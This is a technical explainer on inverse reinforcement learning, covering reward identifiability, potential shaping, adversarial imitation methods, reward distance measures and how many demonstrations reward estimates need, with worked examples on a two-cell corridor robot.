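# Sample inefficiency and reward bias in inverse reinforcement learning

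## Learning a reward from demonstrations: the basic setup

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores what the agent does, and a policy is a rule for choosing what to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. An entry on the online forum LessWrong credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with posing the IRL problem in 1998. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) lists predicting taxi drivers' behaviour and planning footsteps for four-legged robots among the successes of IRL.

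IRL has two common problems. It can require many recorded examples of the behaviour, a lot of trial-and-error practice, or both. It can also learn the wrong reward, sometimes in ways that no amount of further data would correct. Stating either problem precisely requires a model of an agent that acts over time.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the agent starts, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

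For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor that has two cells, A and B, and a charging dock beyond B. The robot starts in A, where it can go forward to B or wait. In B it can go forward into the dock or back to A. Entering the dock earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The dock is an absorbing state, which means the robot never leaves it, and the robot earns no further reward there.

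A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps after the start multiplied by $\gamma^t$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that goes straight from A to the dock collects its reward of 1 on the second step ($t = 1$), for a return of 0.9. If it waits once first, its return is 0.81. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If the robot always goes forward, B has value 1 and A has value 0.9. Backing up from B has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so does waiting in A. Going forward has a higher Q-value in both cells (1 in B, 0.9 in A), so always going forward is optimal.

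One more quantity does a lot of work in what follows. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots,$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$.

For the robot that always goes forward, the occupancy is 1 for "forward in A", 0.9 for "forward in B", and 0 for waiting and backing up. The expected return is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, here 0.9 × 1. Expected return is therefore linear in the reward, with the occupancies as coefficients.

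### The inverse problem

The observer now knows the corridor but not the reward, and has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions would make the observed policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university slides by Oh, derives their answer from the definition of optimality, which requires the expert's action in each state to have a Q-value at least as high as any alternative. Ng and Russell let the reward depend on the state alone, so it is the same for every action and cancels. The expert's action must therefore lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Values are linear in the reward, so this condition is a list of linear inequalities.

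In the corridor the reward depends on the action too, but the same reasoning applies. Write $x$ and $y$ for the unknown rewards of going forward in A and in B, $u$ for waiting and $w$ for backing up. Then B has value $y$, A has value $x+0.9y$, and always going forward is optimal exactly when

$$0.1x+0.09y\ \ge\ u\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.19y\ \ge\ w+0.9x.$$

The true reward, with $y=1$ and the rest 0, passes. So does a penalty of 1 for every move, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. A bonus of 1 for every move fails, because a robot with that reward should stay out of the dock forever. The robot's behaviour therefore rules out some rewards but leaves infinitely many.

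The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem "degeneracy" and identifies it as a key issue. To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell prefer one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also add a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. Standard linear programming software can then find the reward. These preferences are reasonable, but nothing in the robot's behaviour favours a reward concentrated at the dock over a small negative reward for every move.

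### Why not just copy the policy?

The alternative is behavioural cloning, which treats each recorded state and action as a training example and fits a policy by supervised learning, without a reward. It is simple and requires no practice. Its weakness is covariate shift, in which a small mistake takes the learner into a state that the expert seldom or never visited, where the data offer little guidance and another mistake is more likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction but not what to do at one the expert never passed. A learner that has picked up the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that the demonstrations don't include.

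That is the main argument for learning the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) note in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The learner may also have a different body from the expert, so the expert's actions may work poorly for it even though the goal is the same.

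Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself, so copying the demonstrator's policy is not enough. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions a labour economist who wants to infer workers' utility function from their choices between job offers, and a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit. Evans and a co-author, writing on the Alignment Forum, report that Russell and others have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

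Ho and Ermon are less convinced of the need to learn a reward. They observe that many IRL algorithms are judged by how well the resulting policy behaves, and they question the effort of learning a reward that does not directly specify how to act when the only aim is imitation. This objection seems right for a robot that will do the expert's job in the expert's surroundings. It is no longer persuasive when the surroundings change or someone wants to know the goal. But errors in the reward also do the most damage in those cases, because the demonstrations no longer constrain the behaviour.

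### Three families of method

Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$ of known features of the state, which in highway driving might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The expected discounted totals of these features under a policy form a vector, the policy's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$, and the policy's value is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies. On each round, it finds the weights, of length at most 1, that maximize the expert's margin over the best policy on the list. It then solves the decision process for those weights and adds the optimal policy to the list, stopping when the margin falls below a tolerance $\epsilon$. At that point, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, so its return is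 within $\epsilon$ of the expert's under any allowed weights, including the true ones. This guarantee applies to the policy, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. The algorithm also has to solve a decision process on each round, and slides from Brown University (2024) accordingly list adequate knowledge of the dynamics among its assumptions.

Many different patterns of behaviour can share the same feature expectations. To choose among them, the maximum entropy approach, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, considers all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature expectations and selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond that match. When the dynamics are deterministic, as Gammelli and colleagues show, this distribution gives a trajectory $\tau$ with feature totals $f(\tau)$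 a probability proportional to $\exp(w\cdot f(\tau))$. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, but the model still allows for an expert who sometimes takes a worse one. The weights $w$ can then be found by maximum likelihood, which raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of than the model predicts and lowers the weight of any they contain less of. When the dynamics are random, weighting whole trajectories in this way overstates the probability of those that depend on luck, as if the agent could control random outcomes. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what has happened so far.

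The causal version has a convenient consequence. Suppose that an agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus of $\beta$ times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step. In any state it then chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_a q_a\log q_a$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, makes $q_a$ proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$. Kang goes through this derivation with $\beta=1$; for general $\beta$ it gives

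$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,E[V(s')]$, and $V$ and $Q$ now include the entropy bonus. This is the soft-optimal policy. The number $\beta$ is its temperature. At $\beta=0.1$ the corridor robot goes forward 62% of the time in A and 78% of the time in B, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero both figures approach 100%.

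Economists had derived the same formula from a different model. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but payoffs are altered by random shocks that the agent sees and the observer does not. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with matching scale and zero mean, the two models imply the same policy and the same data. Records of states and actions therefore cannot distinguish an agent that randomises from one that responds to hidden shocks, so econometric results about what can be inferred from choices also apply to IRL.

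Adversarial imitation learning grew out of the expense of these methods, many of which run reinforcement learning to completion inside a loop. Ho and Ermon asked what policy comes out if one performs maximum causal entropy IRL and then reinforcement learning on the result. With $\rho_E$ for the expert's occupancy measure and $H(\pi)$ for the policy's causal entropy, they proved that the answer is the policy that minimises

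$$-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E).$$

Here $\psi$ is the penalty the IRL step places on candidate rewards (Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are negative rewards). Its convex conjugate, $\psi^*$, measures the gap between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures. If $\psi$ is constant, the policy matches the expert's occupancies exactly. The reward is a set of Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match, so one can try to match occupancies directly without fully solving for the reward.

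Their algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), does so with a classifier called the discriminator. Let $D(s,a)$ be its estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. In the form that *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) uses, the discriminator solves

$$\max_D\ E_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+E_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert and $\pi$ the learner. (Ho and Ermon's own $D$ is the probability of "learner", which swaps the two logarithms.) The policy trains on a reward that rises with $D$, in their case $-\log(1-D)$, and the two updates alternate. For a fixed learner the best discriminator is $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. Suppose the learner in the corridor waits half the time in A and otherwise behaves like the expert who always goes forward. Its occupancies are 0.91 for going forward in A, 0.91 for waiting and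 0.82 for going forward in B, so $D$ is 0.52 for both forward moves and 0 for waiting. Waiting earns nothing, and the learner does less of it.

Once the learner matches the expert, however, $D$ is one half for every move that either of them makes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, and the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) declines to count GAIL fully as IRL for the same reason. Fu and colleagues' own method, AIRL, builds a reward into the classifier by requiring the form

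$$D=\frac{\exp f}{\exp f+\pi(a|s)}.$$

The reward that trains the policy is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi(a|s)$. At the optimum, $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's policy, which by the soft-optimal formula with $\beta=1$ equals $Q-V$, the advantage of each action. This advantage is a valid reward, but it depends on the dynamics of the training environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward term and a separate term for potential shaping (an added function of states that cancels along trajectories and leaves optimal behaviour unchanged). They show that the reward term can recover the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a technical condition on how the states connect holds.

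### Two kinds of sample

Both demonstrations and interactions are called "samples", which causes a good deal of confusion. A demonstration takes the expert's time. An interaction is a step the learner takes in the environment or a simulator during training. It takes machine time and, on a real robot, causes wear and carries some risk. Demonstration complexity is the number of demonstrations a method needs to reach a stated accuracy, and interaction complexity is the corresponding number of learner steps. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Behavioural cloning uses no interactions. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL is generally efficient in expert data but not in interactions, and that it needed about as many interactions as were used to train the simulated experts from the true reward.

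Kostrikov and colleagues addressed both problems together in a September 2018 paper, *Addressing Sample Inefficiency and Reward Bias in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They later retitled it *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, with a subtitle that refers to adversarial imitation learning instead of inverse reinforcement learning. They used "sample inefficiency" to mean that training needs many interactions with the environment, not many demonstrations.

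Good results with few demonstrations also need careful interpretation, because the number a method needs depends partly on what the experimenter counts as a demonstration. Following Ho and Ermon, Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each expert trajectory to make the task harder. They note that with full trajectories, behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL. Even on the thinned data, Ho and Ermon found cloning more efficient than GAIL on one task, a simulated reaching arm.

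### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

The observer of the corridor may infer the wrong reward because the demonstrations are ambiguous. If every demonstration shows the robot going straight to the dock, a bonus at the dock and a penalty on every move explain the data equally well, and more recordings of the same behaviour would not distinguish them. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, rather than only narrow it down to a set of rewards.

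Sampling error is more familiar. Suppose the robot is soft-optimal with $\beta=0.1$ and the observer knows this. Under the policy formula, the gap between the Q-values of going forward and backing up in B equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The true gap is 0.13. In only ten visits to B, the robot might easily have gone forward six times or nine times, and the estimated gap would then be 0.04 or 0.22. This error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of visits.

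More recordings do not remove a systematic error. For example, a person steering the robot with the same reward and temperature might tend to lose concentration in A and so wait there half the time, whereas the soft-optimal policy would wait only 38% of the time. An observer who treats every pause as a choice will conclude that waiting and going forward are equally good, although the true gap is 0.05. Each new recording makes the observer more confident of the wrong figure. Unlike ambiguity, which leaves the true reward among the candidates, this error leads the observer to rule it out.

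Below, "reward bias" means systematic error in this sense, and a mistaken model of the demonstrator is only one of its sources. The bias that Kostrikov and colleagues described comes from the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward, which can push a learner to prolong or cut short its episodes regardless of what the expert did. A policy can behave well even when the reward contains such errors. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can match the expert's performance with the wrong weights, and the corridor robot would go straight to the dock under either of two quite different rewards.

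## When many rewards explain the same behaviour

An observer who could watch the corridor robot forever, and who had the right model of how it chooses, would have no sampling error and would know the robot's policy exactly, but would still not know its reward. Kalman raised a version of this problem in 1964, when he asked whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a cost function, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

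### What it means to identify a reward

For fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, a model of behaviour is a rule $f$ that assigns to each reward $r$ the policy $f(r)$ of an agent with that reward. The reward is identifiable if different rewards always lead to different policies, so that $f$ has an inverse. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition for both econometrics and IRL. If $f$ has no inverse, an observer of a policy $\pi$ can at most recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that would have produced $\pi$. If the expert strictly maximises return, one reward may have several optimal policies, and the feasible set contains every reward for which $\pi$ is optimal.

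All of this assumes that the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor. If the observer also has to infer the agent's discount factor and its beliefs about the dynamics, it must estimate many more unknowns from the same data.

The all-zero reward is in the feasible set of every strictly optimal expert. If every reward is 0, every policy has a return of 0, so all policies are optimal. A reward of $c$ for every action in every state has the same effect, because every policy then has a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$. (In the corridor, this reward would have to continue in the dock. The bonus for every move ended there, which kept the robot out.) An IRL method that only has to explain optimal behaviour can therefore always succeed by returning zeros.

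### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), described a less trivial way to change a reward without changing behaviour. Choose any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\Phi(s')$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. (They use the opposite sign, which gives the same family of changes because $\Phi$ is arbitrary.) Over a whole trajectory the discounted additions come to

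$$[\Phi(s_0)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma[\Phi(s_1)-\gamma\Phi(s_2)]+\gamma^2[\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_3)]+\cdots=\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each state after the start appears twice in the return, with a minus sign on arrival and a plus sign on departure. Discounting makes the two terms equal in size, so they cancel and only $\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent does not control where it starts, so the change shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect the ranking of policies. The Q-value of every action available in $s$ increases by the same $\Phi(s)$.

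In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be $-10/9$ in both cells and 0 in the dock, with $\gamma=0.9$. This adds $-10/9+0.9\times 10/9=-1/9$ to the reward for a move that stays in the corridor. It adds $-10/9$ to the reward for entering the dock, which changes that reward from 1 to $-1/9$. A robot rewarded only for docking will therefore behave identically to one penalised 1/9 for every move.

### What noisy choices reveal

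The definition of the Q-function rearranges into

$$r(s,a)=A(s,a)+V(s)-\gamma\,E[V(s')],$$

where $V$ is the optimal value and $A=Q-V$ is the advantage of each action. The last two terms are potential shaping with $V$ as the potential, so the policy carries no information about them. It can only carry information about $A$.

A strictly optimal expert reveals little about the advantage function. The chosen action has advantage 0 and every other action has an advantage of 0 or less, but how much less is unknown. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore describes the feasible set by combining any $V$ with any non-positive advantages for the actions that the expert avoids.

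For a soft-optimal expert, the policy formula gives $A=\beta\log\pi$, and so

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,E[V(s')].$$

Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ is completely free here. To see why, pick any function $V$, define $r$ by this formula, and set $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma E[V(s')]$, which equals $\beta\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)$. Then

$$\beta\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)=V(s)+\beta\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=V(s),$$

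so the chosen $V$ satisfies the equation for the soft value function. That equation has only one solution. The chosen $V$ is therefore the value function for this reward, and $\pi$ is its soft-optimal policy. It follows that two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving the equivalent result for discrete choice models in 2002, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend such identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

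With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. A soft-optimal policy gives $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves $n$ unknowns, the values of $V$. A strictly optimal policy gives only inequalities. In the corridor, if the observer knows that the dock has zero reward, there are four unknown rewards. Observing a robot that always goes forward narrows them to a four-dimensional region, while observing a soft-optimal robot narrows them to a two-dimensional surface.

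Noise helps because the frequency of a mistake shows how much worse it is than the best action. The observer of the soft-optimal robot could use that frequency to work out the gap of 0.13 in B, whereas a robot that never backs up shows only that going forward is at least as good. With noise, the observer can also rule out the all-zero reward, because a soft-optimal robot with that reward would back up from B about 99% of the time, since it earns the entropy bonus only while it stays out of the dock. The observer can also rule out a penalty of 1 for every move, which is nine times the penalty that matches the dock bonus, because at $\beta=0.1$ a robot with that penalty would wait in A on fewer than one visit in a thousand.

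This extra information depends on knowing $\beta$, because doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged. It also depends on the noise having the assumed form. Bayesian IRL often assumes that the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^*/\beta)$, where $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal Q-function without an entropy bonus. Lazzati and Metelli show that the advantage is then $\beta\log(\pi(a|s)/\max_{a'}\pi(a'|s))$. In general this gives a different feasible set for the same policy, so an observer who picks the wrong noise model may exclude the true reward.

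### Which changes stay hidden

Skalse and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify kinds of data by which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which introduces another kind of ambiguity. Suppose an action tosses a fair coin. A reward of 1 for either result has the same average as a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails, so both give the same Q-function. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, and it cannot be detected even from the agent's entire Q-function.

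Redistribution and potential shaping change the reward without changing the soft-optimal policy. Many more changes leave the set of optimal policies the same, namely any that keep exactly the same actions optimal in every state. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is one such change, and making a bad action ten times worse is usually another. A single observed optimal policy is consistent with even more rewards, including the all-zero reward.

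The classification also helps in judging whether data are good enough for a purpose. They are if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same is harmless for that purpose. Soft-optimal demonstrations are therefore enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, because neither shaping nor redistribution affects which policies are optimal there. The set of optimal policies is not enough to predict how often a soft-optimal agent will make a particular mistake.

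Changing the dynamics can invalidate these conclusions. If the coin always lands heads instead of being fair, the action is worth 1 under one reward and 2 under the other.

### Swapping the destinations

Potential shaping causes the same problem without randomness. In state $s$, an agent can choose action $a$, which leads to $x$, or action $b$, which leads to $y$. The agent spends one step in $x$ or $y$, and then the episode ends. The true reward is 1 for choosing $a$ and 0 for everything else. Another reward gives 0 for the choice and $1/\gamma$ for being in $x$.

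The reward in $x$ comes one step later, so its discounted value at the moment of choice is $\gamma\times 1/\gamma=1$. Under either reward function, $a$ has value 1 and $b$ has value 0. A strictly optimal agent always chooses $a$, and a soft-optimal agent with $\beta=1$ chooses it 73% of the time. The rival reward function is the true one plus a shaping term whose potential is $1/\gamma$ in $x$ and 0 elsewhere.

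If the destinations are swapped, so that $a$ leads to $y$ and $b$ leads to $x$, then $a$ is still worth 1 and $b$ is worth 0 under the true reward, but the rival reverses these values. An agent that plans with the rival will choose $b$ and earn a true return of zero. An economist who uses the rival to predict the original agent's behaviour will expect it to choose $b$ 73% of the time, but the agent will do so only 27% of the time. More demonstrations from the original environment could not have prevented either error, because both rewards explain the behaviour there equally well.

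This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which holds for every decision process, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. If the term is kept in that form in the new environment, the agent loses 1 on any move into $x$ and gains $1/\gamma$ there, so the two still cancel. The rival reward instead fixes the shaped reward for $a$ at 0, which was correct only while $a$ led to $x$. Cao and colleagues point out that averaging a reward over the next state loses nothing as long as the decision process stays fixed. Rawat and Rust note that once the transition probabilities change, rewards that were observationally equivalent can imply different behaviour.

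### Is ambiguity itself a bias?

Ambiguity can arguably be called a bias, even though it leaves the true reward among the candidates.

1. Unlimited demonstrations determine only a feasible set of rewards.
2. The method returns a single member of that set.
3. The rule that picks this member does not track what the expert actually wants.
4. The members of the set recommend different behaviour where someone will use the reward.

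If all four are true, the user gets a systematic error that more demonstrations will not reduce.

The claim about feasible sets follows from potential shaping, unless the observer restricts the reward in advance or has data of another kind, such as demonstrations from several environments. Returning a single reward is a design choice. A method could instead return the whole set, which will contain the true reward if the method's model of the expert is right. The result would then not be biased, although it may be too vague to use.

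The selection rule is harder to assess. Ng and Russell preferred sparse rewards with a wide margin. Other methods use a prior or a regulariser, and economists commonly fix the reward of one action in each state. In the corridor, a preference for few non-zero rewards will return the dock bonus even when the robot has no liking for the dock and simply dislikes moving, in which case the answer is wrong. The rule adds information if the observer has independent grounds for expecting a sparse reward. Otherwise the result reflects the observer's own preference for sparse rewards. Lazzati and Metelli regard margin maximisation as a heuristic justified mainly for imitation, where the choice of reward matters less.

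A selection rule can also be hard to notice. For instance, a method that allows rewards only on states cannot represent a reward for choosing $a$, so it has to reward the destination instead and arrives at the rival reward. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as myopic. This amounts to choosing a constant $V$, because an agent has no reason to care where its actions lead if every state has the same value.

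Whether it matters which reward in the set is chosen depends on how the reward is used. In the original environment, all the rewards that explain a soft-optimal expert have the same optimal policies, so choosing the wrong one does no harm. They also lead to the same predictions about some changes. If an employer adds a known bonus to one action and the dynamics stay the same, the predicted response is the same for every reward in the set, because the shaping terms still cancel. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and others showing that important classes of such predictions do not depend on which reward is chosen. With a strictly optimal expert, choosing the wrong reward can do harm even in the original environment, because the all-zero reward is feasible and gives a planner no guidance.

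I would call ambiguity a bias only when a method chooses among the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the expert, and someone then uses the chosen reward where the others would favour different behaviour. This is common because people often learn a reward in order to use it elsewhere.

### Acting on the whole set

An agent in a new environment can choose how to act without committing to one reward. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing approaches by how they treat the feasible set. Many methods pick any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. A cautious method chooses the policy that minimises the largest possible loss over all the feasible rewards within some bounds. Others give each reward a weight and minimise the weighted average loss.

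Suppose the destinations have been swapped and the true reward and the rival are the only candidates. The cautious agent chooses $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, which limits its expected loss to one half under either reward. An averaging agent with weight $w$ on the true reward values $a$ at $w$ and $b$ at $1-w$, so it chooses $a$ if $w$ is above one half. The demonstrations do not affect $w$, because both rewards explain them equally well.

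Lazzati and Metelli prove that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, an obvious choice, favours some policies over others. In one of their examples, an agent in state 1 can stay or move to state 2, where both of its actions keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior should give each a probability of one quarter. But for a very patient agent, staying in state 1 is optimal only if the reward for staying exceeds both rewards in state 2, which has a probability of one third. A policy that stays in state 1 and takes a particular action in state 2 therefore has a probability of one sixth.

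They propose bounding the value and advantage functions instead of the rewards, and weighting every reward that meets the bounds equally. For strictly optimal experts, all deterministic policies in the original environment then have equal weight. A similar result holds for each noisy model, provided no action is too rare. Because expected return is linear in the reward, minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward, which they call the reward centroid.

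Positive and negative values of $V$ are equally likely under the prior, so the shaping terms average to zero and only the advantages remain in the centroid. After rescaling, the centroid for a strictly optimal expert is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. In states that the expert never visits, every action gets 1 divided by the number of actions. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the centroid is $\log\pi(a|s)$. Under the Bayesian model, it is $\log(\pi(a|s)/\max_{a'}\pi(a'|s))$.

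These formulas reward the agent for repeating the expert's actions. In the example with the swapped destinations, the soft-optimal centroid is −0.31 for $a$ and −1.31 for $b$, so the agent chooses $a$. This is the right choice if the expert valued the action itself, but not if the expert wanted to reach $x$. Lazzati and Metelli prove a general version of this result for the Bayesian model. If the expert visits every state and the new environment imposes no extra constraints, planning with the centroid reproduces the policy that was optimal in the old environment, whatever the new dynamics are. This happens because the expert's most frequent action always earns 0 and any other action earns less. When they reversed the effect of the arrow actions in grid simulations, the agent still tried to replay the expert's actions.

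The soft-optimal centroid also assigns a reward of at most $-\log 2\approx -0.69$ per visit to a state where the expert divides its choices evenly between two actions, while a state where the expert nearly always takes the same action can receive a higher reward, close to zero. The shaping terms account for this difference in the old environment but not under new dynamics, so a planner may steer towards states where the expert consistently chose one action, even if the expert did not want to be there.

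Lazzati and Metelli also prove that their priors can be biased in new environments. In their counterexample, both actions in state 1 originally keep the agent there, but in the new environment one of them leads to state 2. The prior gives the two policies equal weight in the original environment but not in the new one. With the bound on advantages set to 2, their formulas imply that staying gets one third of the weight and leaving gets two thirds. They use the prior as a mathematical device for cases where nothing else is known, and do not claim that experts' rewards follow it. It seems a reasonable default in such cases, especially when the new environment forbids some of what the expert did, but it does not recover the expert's motive.

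### Measuring the distance between rewards

Testing an IRL method against a known reward requires measuring how far the inferred reward is from the known one. A useful distance first removes the differences that don't affect behaviour. Subtracting one reward from the other leaves them in. For example, the dock bonus and the penalty of 1/9 per move differ by 10/9 at the dock, yet they produce the same behaviour.

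Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). It first replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s')+E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the tester draws the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ independently from fixed distributions. If one substitutes a pure shaping term for $R$, the whole expression comes to zero, so two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for rewards that are exactly opposed.

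EPIC does not use the environment's dynamics, so it may compare rewards on transitions that cannot happen, such as choosing $a$ and arriving in $y$ before the swap. The true reward and the rival differ on that transition, so the EPIC distance between them can be positive even though they are equivalent in the original environment.

Skalse and colleagues (2024) account for the environment's dynamics with a family of distances between rewards called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One version fixes a reference policy, replaces each reward with the advantages of the actions under that policy, scales the advantages to length 1, and measures the distance between the two results. In the corridor, with "always go forward" as the reference policy, the dock bonus gives waiting an advantage of −0.09 and backing up −0.19. A penalty of 1 per move gives −0.81 and −1.71, nine times as much in both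 cases. The scaled advantages are therefore identical, and the distance is zero.

Suppose the reference policy in the swapped-destinations example chooses $a$ and $b$ equally often. Before the swap, both rewards give $a$ an advantage of 0.5 and $b$ an advantage of −0.5, so the distance is zero. After the swap, the true reward gives the same advantages but the rival reverses them, so the distance is the greatest possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is true. The bounds apply to the environment whose dynamics were used to compute the distance, so a tester who cares about transfer has to use the new environment's dynamics.

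## How many demonstrations a reward estimate needs

Real observers have a limited number of demonstrations, so they face sampling error as well as ambiguity. The number they need depends on their purpose, despite IRL's reputation for needing many. An engineer may only want a policy that performs as well as the expert in the same environment. An economist may want the numerical weights in a reward function of known form, and a cautious analyst may want the whole feasible set of reward functions. Even in the smallest decision problem, a dataset that is ample for the engineer can be almost useless to the economist.

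### One state and two actions

Suppose an agent chooses once between a good action and a bad one, and the episode then ends. Each demonstration is a single choice. The agent is soft-optimal with $\beta=1$, and the observer knows this. The choices can reveal only the gap $g$ between the two rewards, not their level. The policy formula gives the good action a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-g})$, which rearranges to

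$$g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The observer estimates $p$ by the fraction of good choices in $N$ demonstrations and puts it into this formula. The fraction has variance $p(1-p)/N$. The slope of the formula is $1/(p(1-p))$, so a small error in $p$ becomes an error in $g$ that is larger by that factor. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore about

$$\left(\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\right)^2\times\frac{p(1-p)}{N}=\frac{1}{N\,p(1-p)}.$$

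Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 demonstrations if $p=0.5$, about 1,100 if $p=0.9$ and about 10,100 if $p=0.99$. The more reliably the expert chooses the good action, the more demonstrations it takes to estimate how much better that action is.

The Fisher information in one choice, $p(1-p)$, measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. At $p=0.5$, increasing the gap by 1 raises the probability of the good action to 73%, and a few dozen demonstrations would be enough to detect the difference. At $p=0.99$, the same increase raises it only to 99.6%. The likelihood is nearly flat there, so a wide range of gaps fits the data about equally well.

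With 100 demonstrations, the standard error of the estimated $p$ falls from 0.05 at $p=0.5$ to 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The expert is therefore easier to copy when $p$ is close to 1, although the reward gap is harder to measure there.

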